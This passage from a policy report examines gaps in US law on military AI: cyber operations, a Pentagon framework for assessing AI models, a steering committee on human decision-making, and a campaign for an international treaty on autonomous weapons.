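| Does it reach cyber operations? | No | Yes, if they use AI, but only through general AI policy | Unclear | Unclear |

The two "unclear" entries for cyber operations matter because an AI agent that hacks an enemy's network also selects targets. Neither Liang's nor NOTUS's account of the bills mentions cyber operations. NSPM-11 would require the agent to be controllable and tested, but not to go through the senior review. If Congress wants that review for dangerous cyber tools, it will probably have to name them in the legislation, because the directive it would write into law excludes them.

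An existing law could fill part of the gap for foundation models before any of these changes take effect. The 2026 defence policy act created a team, led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer, to write a framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. The framework is due by June 2027 and must cover testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028.

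The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. Maven should easily qualify, but a model that 30 people use to plan secret raids would not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the most powerful systems may have few users. They also think the deadlines are slow for a field where companies release new models many times a year.

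The same act created a steering committee on advanced AI under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. By 31 January 2027, the committee must give Congress a strategy with safeguards to "maintain appropriate human decision-making". As of the end of June 2026, there was no public evidence that it had met.

### The campaign for a treaty

Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons and wants a binding international treaty. Unlike a directive or an act of Congress, a treaty could also restrain other countries. US governments of both parties have opposed a new treaty, arguing that the law of war already applies to these weapons and that they could reduce civilian casualties. In NSPM-11, Trump accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that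 is true, those countries might refuse to join a treaty or secretly break it, and inspectors would struggle to prove that a drone had chosen its own target. This is a serious objection to relying on a treaty, but not to Congress protecting the American review.
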